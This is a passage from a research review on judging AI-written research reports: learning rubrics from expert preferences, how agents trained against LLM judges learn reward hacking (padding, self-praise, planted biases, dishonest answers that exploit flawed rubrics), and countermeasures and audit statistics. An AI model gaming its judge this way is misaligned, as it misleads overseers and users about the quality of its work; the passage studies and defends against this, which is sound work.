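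Experts can choose between two reports faster than they can write a rubric. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses such choices to train a model that writes a rubric for any new question. Three of 16 experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of machine-written reports, and the majority's choice became the label. People and a checking model had already removed the weaker reports, so the two reports in a pair were often close in quality.

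In training, the rubric generator writes several rubrics for the same question. A judge model uses each rubric to mark both reports, and a report's score is the weighted average of its marks. A rubric earns a preference reward of +1 if the experts' preferred report gets the higher score, and −1 otherwise. The full reward is

$$R=\lambda_{\text{pref}}R_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_{\text{llm}}R_{\text{llm}}+R_{\text{fmt}}$$

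where $R_{\text{llm}}$ is another judge's opinion of the rubric's coherence and coverage, $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is a penalty for a badly formatted rubric, and each $\lambda$ is a weight. GRPO then makes the higher-scoring rubrics more likely. No expert has to say why one report is better, because the generator finds criteria that reproduce the choice.

The table shows how often each method picked the experts' preferred report on held-out questions. The trained generators are all versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

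| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 compares the reports directly | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 writes a rubric for each question | 60.8% |
| Generator trained to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% |
| Generator trained on the quality judge's reward | 61.5% |
| Generator trained on the preference reward | 64.8% |
| Generator trained on the full reward | 65.7% |

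The general rubric did no better than chance on these pairs. Most of the improvement over imitation came from the human preferences, and the quality judge added about a point.

The published percentages are all consistent with a test set of 574 pairs. If the test set was that size, the best generator's rubrics were right on 28 more pairs than GPT-5's. If the two results were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 10 points, so the advantage is likely but not certain. The other trained generator, based on the smaller Qwen3-14B, reached 65.2%, which makes it less plausible that the best generator's result was luck.

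Lv and colleagues report that two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs and treat this as a practical upper limit for the generator. That is correct only if every disagreement comes from pairs on which experts are equally likely to choose either option. If experts instead err independently and equally often on all pairs, each takes the common view 83% of the time, and a judge that always took that view would match the majority of three experts on about 92% of pairs. A fourth expert would match the majority on 71% of pairs under the first assumption and 78% under the second. The generator matches it less often than a fourth expert would under either assumption, and it may have much more room for improvement than Lv and colleagues suggest.

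On DeepResearch Bench, a research agent trained with rubrics from the best rubric generator scored 49.3, compared with 43.4 for one trained with GPT-5's rubrics. Automated judges gave these scores, so the scores don't show that experts would see the same improvement.

### Experts' views of today's reports

All of these methods fit the judge to what experts currently think a good report contains. The machine-written reports in the studies by Sharma and Lv, and in DEER and *LitReview Arena*, came from models released by the end of 2025. Newer agents may make mistakes that the judge's guidance and examples don't cover.

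Better reports may also be harder to judge. *Autorubric* compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges on 931 criteria for each of three agents. The two judges' agreement (kappa) was 0.65 on reports by Grok 3, the weakest agent, but 0.40 on those by Google's deep-research agent, the strongest, and 0.31 on the most important criteria for that agent. Judges can easily see that a weak report fails many criteria, but with a strong one they have to decide whether an analysis is good enough. These figures cover only agreement between the two judges, but Hwang and colleagues' judge also agreed least with experts on the two agents that the experts ranked highest.

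A judge fitted to existing preferences can also penalise good work that departs from them. *LitReview Arena* warns that LitJudge might favour familiar structures and fashionable research directions over unconventional but valuable reviews. DEER's guidance carries a similar risk, because its judge can't give a high score to a report that misses a requirement, whatever its other strengths. A report could lose marks for leaving out one of the twelve required points on value iteration, even if it showed that the point was irrelevant.

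## What happens to agreement when an agent is trained against the judge?

Developers usually measure agreement on reports by agents that were not trained against the judge. Such training tends to push an agent towards the kinds of report that the judge overrates, so the measured agreement rate may no longer apply.

### How training finds the judge's errors

A judge's score can be split into the quality that experts would see in a report and the judge's error. In a validation study, the judge overrates some reports and underrates others, but a good judge still picks the better report most of the time. Training favours reports that the judge overrates, since an agent can earn a high reward either by writing a good report or by writing one that the judge overrates.

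Random errors in the judge's scores do little lasting harm, because a trait that earns a bonus by chance is unlikely to earn it again. Consistent errors do more harm. If the judge always overrates needless detail, every report that contains it gets a bonus, and the agent learns to add more.

GRPO can also magnify a small bias, because it subtracts the group's average from each report's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four reports are equally good, but the judge scores three of them 0.50 and overrates the fourth at 0.52. That report is only 0.015 above the group's average but gets an advantage of 1.7. In the earlier GRPO example, a report 0.1 above the average got only 1.4. As an agent's reports become more alike in quality, the judge's errors account for more of the remaining differences in their scores.

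Suppose 60% of an agent's reports are thin, and both the experts and the judge give them 4 out of 10. Another 39% are solid, and both give them 7. The last 1% are padded with impressive but pointless detail, and the experts give them 5 while the judge gives them 8. In each round of training, every extra point from the judge doubles how often a kind of report appears relative to the others. Pairwise agreement here counts only pairs of reports of different kinds.

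| Rounds of training | Thin | Solid | Padded | Experts' average | Judge's average | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 5.2 | 5.2 | 98% |
| 1 | 15% | 80% | 4% | 6.5 | 6.6 | 80% |
| 2 | 2% | 89% | 9% | 6.8 | 7.0 | 21% |
| 5 | 0% | 55% | 45% | 6.1 | 7.5 | 0% |
| 8 | 0% | 13% | 87% | 5.3 | 7.9 | 0% |

The judge never changes, and it gets only one kind of comparison wrong, between padded and solid reports. Before training, that comparison makes up less than 2% of the pairs, and a validation sample of 200 reports would contain about two padded ones. After five rounds, it makes up almost all of the pairs. The reports improve at first, because the judge is right to prefer solid reports to thin ones. By the eighth round, experts think the reports are barely better than before training, although the judge's average score has risen by almost three points.

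Researchers had already seen this rise and fall with reward models, which are language models trained on people's preferences to give an answer a single score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that the "gold" score, their measure of true quality, rises and then falls as training against the reward model continues, according to a summary in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

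Rubrics might prevent this, since a judge that checks specific criteria has less room for vague preferences. Several experiments have tested the idea, mostly on research plans and long answers to questions. Only one of the experiments below trained an agent on cited research reports.

### A second judge stops agreeing

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* describes training Qwen3-30B to write research plans of up to 750 words, with a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. The writer received only the research goal, while the judge also received a ten-item rubric and a reference solution, both based on a published paper. The judge counted an item as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific, well justified and efficient in cost and effort.

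During training, the researchers also had a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, score the plans against the same rubrics. The training judge's scores kept rising, but Claude's began to diverge from them after about step 120. The clearest disagreement was about cost and effort, where the training judge rated the plans as increasingly efficient and Claude rated them as less so. After about step 140, Claude's specificity scores also no longer matched the gains in the training judge's. The researchers noticed more superfluous details in the later plans and suspected that these were inflating the training judge's scores. They used the model from step 100 for their main results.

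Both judges used the same rubrics, so they diverged because they applied the criteria differently. Their divergence doesn't show that experts would have diverged from the training judge at the same point. When Claude and two other frontier models compared pairs of plans, their majority verdict agreed only weakly with the experts' (kappa 0.30). The experts compared the original model only with the chosen trained model. They preferred the trained model's plans overall but rated them less feasible, which supports Claude's criticism of their cost and effort. The researchers didn't train on Claude's scores, but they used them to choose the training settings and the stopping point.

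### Errors in applying the rubric

A falling score from a second judge could mean that the training judge misapplies the rubric, or that the rubric leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested the two explanations separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions, once with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the answers against the same rubrics.

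Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects 8 of those points, the rate is 40%.

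| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria. By the end of training, the panel rejected about two-thirds of the new credits the judge gave. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the medical run with larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

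Two results suggest that the model trained with the weak judge learned to exploit it. The panel's score levelled off while the weak judge's kept climbing. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, that model peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge rose to 0.319 by step 350 and stayed close to that level. GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench responses, so these scores also depend on a language model. A rising exploitation rate alone would not show exploitation, because a model gradually runs out of criteria that it can really satisfy, and even a constant number of random false credits would then make up a growing share of new credits.

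Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with human experts, using answers that did not come from models trained against the judges. Macro-F1 was about 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science for the weak judge, and 0.80 in both for the strong one. The judges differed by just 0.04 to 0.06 in this validation study, yet training against them gave very different results. The panel members scored 0.79 to 0.81 against the experts, about the same as the strong judge, so some of the credits that the panel rejected under the strong judge may have been correct. They call their exploitation rates a lower bound because the whole panel has to reject a credit, but that is true only if experts would reject it as well.

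The judges' errors were mostly of three kinds. In 36% of 53,447 cases, the training judge gave full credit when an answer met only part of a requirement. In 35%, it credited something that was not in the answer, and in 29% it accepted a loosely related point in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. Language models sorted the cases into these categories, so the shares are approximate.

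A panel of three frontier models is expensive to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that needs no second judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions, and measured how likely the same model was to write those answers without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\text{average}\left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}}-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

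where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to write unprompted what it would write with the rubric in view. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it never signalled that training with the weak judge should stop. However, $\Delta$ measures only how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't warn of anything the rubric omits.

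### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one an agent is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by adding a known bias. Their reward was

$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score and $b$ is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, for a total of eight runs.

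The model exploited the bias in six runs. In the other two, the rewarded feature was probably so rare in the model's answers that training could seldom reinforce it. The table shows when exploitation began in the six runs. It also gives the odds ratio between the feature and a good clean score over the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
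|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

On both tasks, the model exploited a feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good answers. Ordinary training reinforces such a feature along with the good work around it, so the model produces the feature and receives the bonus more often. Six runs is a small sample, but the model exploited the features in the same order when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus.

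If a judge overrates a feature that usually accompanies good work, it will mostly agree with experts, though for the wrong reason. In research reports, length and a tidy structure are obvious candidates. A validation study may therefore be least likely to reveal the biases that training exploits first.

Late exploitation could still do great damage. Training without a planted bias raised the health model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. With the other two bonuses, the model finished slightly above its starting score but below the run without a planted bias. On an instruction-following benchmark, all three exploiting models finished below their starting scores. The bonuses were large and easy to earn, so these runs show how exploitation develops but can't show how often it happens with ordinary judges.

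Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find when exploitation began from training logs. It could read the questions, answers, rubrics and visible scores, but not the clean score, and it compared early answers with later ones. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average across the six runs. Simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, raised no alarm in three of them. A change of style is easier to notice when early and late answers are side by side. All six runs contained exploitation, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

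### Gaps and mistakes in the rubric

The rubric itself may also be at fault if it omits something important. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. In the medical run with the strong training judge, the three models on the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not.

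The panel without rubrics also scored the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long as the original's and contained more false claims. The rubrics encouraged this, because about 90% of their weight went to criteria that an answer could satisfy by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to criteria that required the judge to check correctness or penalise unwanted content.

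Rubrics for research reports could easily have the same imbalance, because listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. The medical result doesn't show how large the effect would be for reports, which readers expect to be long. The instructions to the panel without rubrics also favoured short answers, with a warning against padding and a rule that a long answer with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate one. A reader who cared most about coverage might have preferred the trained model. No physicians compared the two models' answers, so the strength of an expert's preference is unknown.

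A rubric can also contain mistakes. Language models often write the rubrics used in training, and *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily a dishonest answer can exploit such rubrics. Each of its 169 tasks supplies a small set of documents and demands a conclusion that they can't support, so an honest answer has to point this out.

In the test, one model writes a rubric from the question and documents. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible. A judge then uses the rubric to score that answer and a prepared honest one. Finally, Claude Opus 5 checks its own answer against a certificate, which lists the claims the documents do and do not support. A rubric counts as exploited if that answer violates the certificate but scores at least as well as the honest one.

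One task required an exact probability that a drug prevents a disease, but the documents reported no prevention trials. The rubric treated the lack of trials as proof that the probability was zero, so an answer of 0.0% scored 100 and the honest answer scored 36.

On 150 of the tasks, answers exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models had written the rubrics. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate and GPT-5.4-mini the highest. On 45 tasks chosen for difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered their rates on the difficult tasks, but only to between 22% and 49%. Rubrics based on the certificates were never exploited on these tasks, though this is partly because the final check used the same certificates.

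Exploitation rates depend heavily on which model performs the final check. In a further test with answers written by GPT-5.5, Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only that model. The rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6-sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The figures from 8% to 26% all come from checks by Claude Opus 5, so another checker might have produced much higher rates.

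No model was trained to exploit these rubrics, and the answers were not research reports. The answer-writing model could read the rubric, whereas an agent in training has to discover the rubric's faults by trial and error. A mistake in a single rubric may therefore do little harm, but an agent can learn to exploit one that recurs across many questions, such as rewarding a definite answer when the evidence is inconclusive. This kind of mistake matters for deep-research agents because they often face inconclusive evidence.

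### Rubrics that change during training

One way to limit exploitation is to update the rubric as the agent changes. Shao and colleagues did this when they trained DR Tulu, an agent that writes cited research reports. Before training, a language model searched the web for each question and used the results to write an initial rubric, which stayed in use throughout training. At each step, the agent wrote eight reports on a question, and the rubric-writing model added new criteria after reading the reports, their search results and the existing criteria.

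The new criteria could reward a strength that the old ones had missed or penalise a bad habit, such as copying passages word for word from sources to make citations look accurate. To keep the rubric short, a program dropped any added criterion on which all eight reports scored the same, then kept up to five of the rest, choosing those with the most varied scores.

Training without the added criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. This could be because fixed rubrics become easier to exploit over time, or because the new criteria also gave the agent credit for useful information that the initial search had missed. The benchmark scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and they came from automated judges. One of the three benchmarks was ScholarQA-CS2, where Hwang and colleagues' judge matched experts on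 only about half of the pairs.

Shao and colleagues acknowledge that exploitation may have continued. Within a training run, reward and benchmark scores usually rose together, but the models with the highest reward did not always score highest on the benchmarks. They suggest that the agent may have learned preferences specific to the training judge, or that the training rubrics and the benchmarks emphasized different qualities.

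Changing the rubric works only if the model that writes it detects the bad habit. In the main run, GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored the reports, so the two may have shared blind spots. If both models rated a padded report highly, the rubric would not gain a penalty for padding.

### Rubric dropout

Yang and colleagues tried a simpler method that leaves the criteria as they are. At each training step, a program ignores a random share of the rubric, usually 30% or 50%, and calculates the reward from the rest:

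$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is the judge's yes-or-no mark on criterion $k$, $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, and $m_k$ is 1 if the program keeps the criterion and 0 if it drops it. The judge marks all the answers in a group on the same criteria, because GRPO could not compare them fairly otherwise. The next step uses a new random selection of criteria, so a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer raises the reward at every step.

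Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 4 points on a single criterion with weight 4, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria with weight 1. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of that lead is 2 points for the first answer and 1 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the reward for a trick that exploits one criterion less reliable than the reward for broad improvement. The trick still raises the reward on average, so some incentive to use it remains. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only as an intuition.

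Qwen3 models of three sizes were trained on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also marked the models' answers to separate questions. The scientific questions came from ResearchQA, which covers scholarly topics, but the answers were not research reports and met almost none of the citation criteria.

Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell more steeply, from 67.5% to about 46%. By then, every answer in the science run reached the length limit, and the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. The table compares the largest model's results with and without dropout. Overclaimed criteria are those the training judge accepted and Claude rejected.

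| Measure | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 50% dropout | Science, no dropout | Science, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's highest score | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Claude's average score, steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Overclaimed criteria, steps 400–600 | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout raised the late score by 7 points in science and 2 in medicine, with little change in the peak. It reduced the decline but did not stop it. The science score fell about 16 points from its peak, compared with about 21 without dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the late medical score slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little.

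The evidence is stronger in science than in medicine. In science, dropout raised the late score by 2 to 7 points at all three model sizes. Most of the medical gains were smaller, and nearly every result comes from a single training run. The exception is the middle-sized medical model with 50% dropout, which Yang and colleagues trained twice, getting late scores of 26.2% and 23.1%. The run without dropout scored 23.2%, so the published 3-point gain appears in only one of the two runs.

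Many rubrics contain several criteria that cover nearly the same thing. If ordinary dropout removes each of two such criteria with a 50% chance, it removes both only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried block dropout, which groups similar criteria and drops them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in their six published comparisons. The largest gain again comes from the middle-sized medical model and is measured against the weaker of its two ordinary dropout runs. In the earlier pair of runs, block dropout scored about a point lower.

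Yang and colleagues also tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. Its late medical score was 27.0%, lower than with no countermeasure, and it had the highest share of overclaimed criteria. They suggest that answers may differ most on the criteria that the model is learning to exploit. The result suggests that how much reports differ on a criterion is a poor sign of its value. DR Tulu also favours criteria on which reports differ, but the result doesn't mean that its rubrics make exploitation worse, because it adds new criteria as well.

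Stopping at the right time would have helped more than dropout did. Without dropout, the science model's best score was 67.5%, 10 points above its average late in training with dropout. A developer watching only the training judge's score would have had no reason to stop there, because that score was still rising. The peak was visible in Claude's scores, but Yang and colleagues point out that Claude is not ground truth either, and its errors could change as the answers change.

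## How can held-out expert audits reveal exploitation, and how large must they be?

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) points out that training is bound to raise the scores given by the judge used in training. A second judge may share some of that judge's biases. Experts provide a more independent check, as long as their verdicts are never used in the reward. One check before training isn't enough, because a fixed judge can come to agree less with people as the cases it scores change. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift" in deployed systems, and training can cause it too.

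### How an audit works

Suppose a developer saves a copy of an agent, called a checkpoint, after 100 training steps and another after 300. The judge scores the later checkpoint higher, and the developer wants to know whether experts would too.

The audit starts with reserved questions that the agent must never train on. The developer should keep them off the public web, where a deep-research agent could find them, and shouldn't use them to choose settings or checkpoints. *Autorubric* monitored ten checkpoints on the same 81 questions and reported the best one, which scored 0.795. The paper acknowledges that no stopping rule was fixed in advance and that these repeated measurements are not independent confirmation. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average.

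Both checkpoints then answer every reserved question with the same tools and budget. A program puts the two reports into the same format and shuffles their order. An expert in the question's field picks the better report and records why before seeing any judge's verdict. The judge compares the same pairs. Because each expert reads reports from both checkpoints, a strict expert is equally strict with both.

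Before anyone sees a result, the developer writes down the number of pairs, the statistical test and what they will do after each outcome. With 200 pairs and no ties, the rule might be to adopt the later checkpoint only if experts prefer it in at least 115. A checkpoint that is no better than the earlier one would pass about 2% of the time, and one that experts prefer in 60% of comparisons would pass about 79% of the time.

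A sign of exploitation is that the judge prefers a later checkpoint's reports to an earlier one's, but the experts don't. For example, if the judge prefers the later report on 140 of the 200 pairs and the experts prefer it on only 85, the agent has probably learned to exploit the judge. If the experts prefer it on 120, the reports have probably improved, even though the judge's count is higher.

A gap between the two counts is weak evidence of exploitation by itself, because experts make mistakes. Suppose the later report really is better in 80% of pairs, and an expert recognises the better report 80% of the time. Experts will then prefer the later report in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs, while a perfect judge will prefer it in 80%. But random mistakes can only pull the experts' share towards 50%, not below it, so they can't explain a clear expert majority for the earlier checkpoint.

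Yang and colleagues note that a constant bias also can't explain why one judge's curve rises while another's falls, because it only shifts a judge's whole curve up or down. The same is true of experts who are always too generous. But a bias towards something that becomes more common during training, such as length, can produce this pattern.

Comparing checkpoints shows whether the reports have improved. If training is to continue, the auditor also needs to know whether the judge can still rank the later checkpoint's reports. To test this, experts compare pairs of reports from the same checkpoint, and the auditor measures how often the judge agrees with them. Lower agreement at the later checkpoint may mean that the judge has become less reliable, or that the reports have become too similar in quality for anyone to rank well. Having two experts read some of the pairs helps to separate these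 explanations, because similar reports would also lower the agreement between experts.

### How many pairs an audit needs

Suppose the judge agreed with experts on 70% of pairs at the earlier checkpoint, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 60%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, counting rises as well as falls. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two rates and $\bar p$ for their average, each checkpoint needs

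$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

pairs, where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. For 0.70 and 0.60 this gives 356 pairs per checkpoint, or 712 in all. A fall to 65% would take about 1,375 pairs per checkpoint, because halving the change roughly quadruples the sample.

Small tests can catch very large changes. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes starting with about 20 questions, because an early change to a prompt might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%. About 15 questions per version would be enough to detect a change that large. Two checkpoints from the same training run usually differ far less, so comparing them takes more questions.

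Experts' mistakes make the judge's decline look smaller than it is. If a single expert recognises the better report 80% of the time and errs independently of the judge, a fall in agreement from 70% to 60% means the judge's accuracy fell from 83% to 67%. A drop in accuracy from 83% to 73% would lower agreement by only six points, and the audit would need about 960 pairs per checkpoint to detect it.

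Asking three experts to vote on each pair reduces these mistakes, but on the same assumptions, detecting the drop from 83% to 67% would then take about 189 pairs, or 567 ratings instead of 356. It is more efficient to have experts rate more pairs once each, with a second expert assigned to only some of them.

Comparing the two checkpoints directly can take fewer pairs because the judge and the experts rate the same pairs. Suppose the judge prefers the later checkpoint on 70% of pairs, experts prefer it on 50%, and the judge and experts disagree on 40% of pairs overall. About 77 pairs are enough to show that the two preference rates differ. But the 95% interval around the experts' 50% would then run from 39% to 61%, so the later checkpoint could still be somewhat better or worse. Showing that experts prefer the earlier checkpoint takes about 194 pairs if they truly prefer it on 60% of pairs.

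### What the audit costs

In Hwang and colleagues' main setting, comparing three reports took 45 to 50 minutes and paid about $31 an hour. At that rate, 356 pairs take 119 three-report comparisons, or about 95 hours and $2,900, for one checkpoint. Auditing both checkpoints costs twice as much.

That estimate treats the three pairs from one comparison as independent, which they aren't. If an expert ranks report A above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. If the judge overrates A, the error can affect both pairs that include A. When the results within a comparison have an average correlation of $\rho$, the auditor needs $1+2\rho$ times as many pairs. The table assumes that $\rho$ is either 0 or 0.3. Comparisons with separate grades take 90 minutes each.

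| Costs for one checkpoint, one expert per comparison | Comparisons | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs, overall ranking only | 119 | 95 | $2,900 |
| Correlated pairs, overall ranking only | 190 | 150 | $4,700 |
| Independent pairs, separate grades | 119 | 180 | $5,500 |
| Correlated pairs, separate grades | 190 | 285 | $8,800 |

Ties further increase the number of pairs an audit needs. In one comparison in the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report*, 19 of 70 pairs had no winner. At that rate, an auditor who drops ties would have to collect about 490 pairs to keep 356.

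These sums are small next to the cost of training a large model, but the right experts can be hard to find. Step-DeepResearch reports a scarcity of senior specialists who understand language models and are willing to evaluate them. It also warns against comparing every system with every other. On ten questions, comparing one model with five others takes 50 comparisons, while comparing all six with one another takes 150. An audit can likewise save effort by comparing each new checkpoint with a single fixed one.

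### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

A developer will want to audit more than once, since exploitation can begin at any point in training. But a test's 5% false-alarm rate holds only if the auditor runs it once. Ten independent audits of an agent that never gets worse have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. If the auditor instead adds to a single sample and tests it after each of ten equal batches, the chance is about 19%. Similarly, an auditor who keeps testing until the later checkpoint wins will often see it win by luck.

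Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every new observation can cause frequent false alarms. When *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) did this to compare a judge's scores with human labels, the test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

One remedy is to divide the 5% false-alarm rate equally among the planned looks. With ten looks, each would have a rate of 0.5%, and detecting the fall from 70% to 60% at any one of them would take about 605 pairs per checkpoint instead of 356.

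Li uses a different kind of test, which stays valid however often the auditor looks. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. An auditor could use the same idea to test whether the later checkpoint is at least as good as the earlier one. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and updates it after each pair:

$$W_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+0.2\,x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the expert prefers the earlier checkpoint's report and −1 if the expert prefers the later one's, so each verdict multiplies the stake by 1.2 or 0.8. If experts don't favour the earlier checkpoint, the stake isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the stake after every pair and raise the alarm when it reaches 20.

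The audit takes about 150 pairs on average if experts prefer the earlier checkpoint 60% of the time, and about 50 if they prefer it 70% of the time. It therefore ends sooner and uses less expert time when the decline is severe.

### Correcting the judge's scores with a few expert ratings

Experts can read only a small share of an agent's reports, but their ratings can correct the judge's average over all of them. The method is called prediction-powered inference. If the judge scores $N$ reports and experts also score $n$ reports, the corrected average is

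$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}j_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(e_k-j_k)$$

The first term is the judge's average, and the second is the average difference between the expert's score $e_k$ and the judge's score $j_k$ on the audited reports. If the judge gives 2,000 reports an average of 7.4 out of 10, and experts score 100 audited reports 0.9 points lower than the judge on average, the corrected average is 6.5. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that for yes-or-no labels this estimate is unbiased at any sample size if the audited reports are an independent sample from the same population.

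How much expert time this saves depends on how closely the judge's scores correlate with the experts' on individual reports. In the example, suppose the standard deviation is 1.5 for the experts' scores, 1.2 for the judge's, and 1.0 for the differences between them. Combined with the judge's scores, the 100 expert ratings are then as informative as about 210 expert ratings alone. But this requires a correlation of 0.75 between the judge and the experts. If the correlation is 0.4, the differences vary as much as the experts' own scores, so the correction saves no expert time.

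The same limit applies to win-or-lose verdicts. If experts split about evenly between two checkpoints, the plain correction helps only when the judge disagrees with them on fewer than about a quarter of pairs. RACE, the DeepResearch Bench judge, disagreed with experts on 29% of pairs, so using its verdicts would make the estimate slightly less precise.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a later version of the method that avoids this loss by giving the judge's scores less weight when they are less informative. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the experts', the best weight makes 100 expert ratings as informative as about 120 would be without the judge. Many judges of research reports would offer no more than this modest gain.

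The method has worked with few labels where answers are easy to check. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), labels for 5% of the answers were enough to produce model rankings that correlated with the true rankings at 0.77 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.79 on Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Research reports have no answer keys, so audits have to rely on noisy expert ratings instead.

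The auditor also has to choose the reports at random. Most versions of the method assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. If experts read only the reports that look suspicious, the correction will probably be too large for the rest.

### Why the correction doesn't last

The judge's average error changes as the agent changes. In the earlier example of thin, solid and padded reports, the judge's average matched the experts' before training but was 2.6 points too high after eight rounds. A correction estimated at the start would have been zero, so it would have hidden the whole decline.

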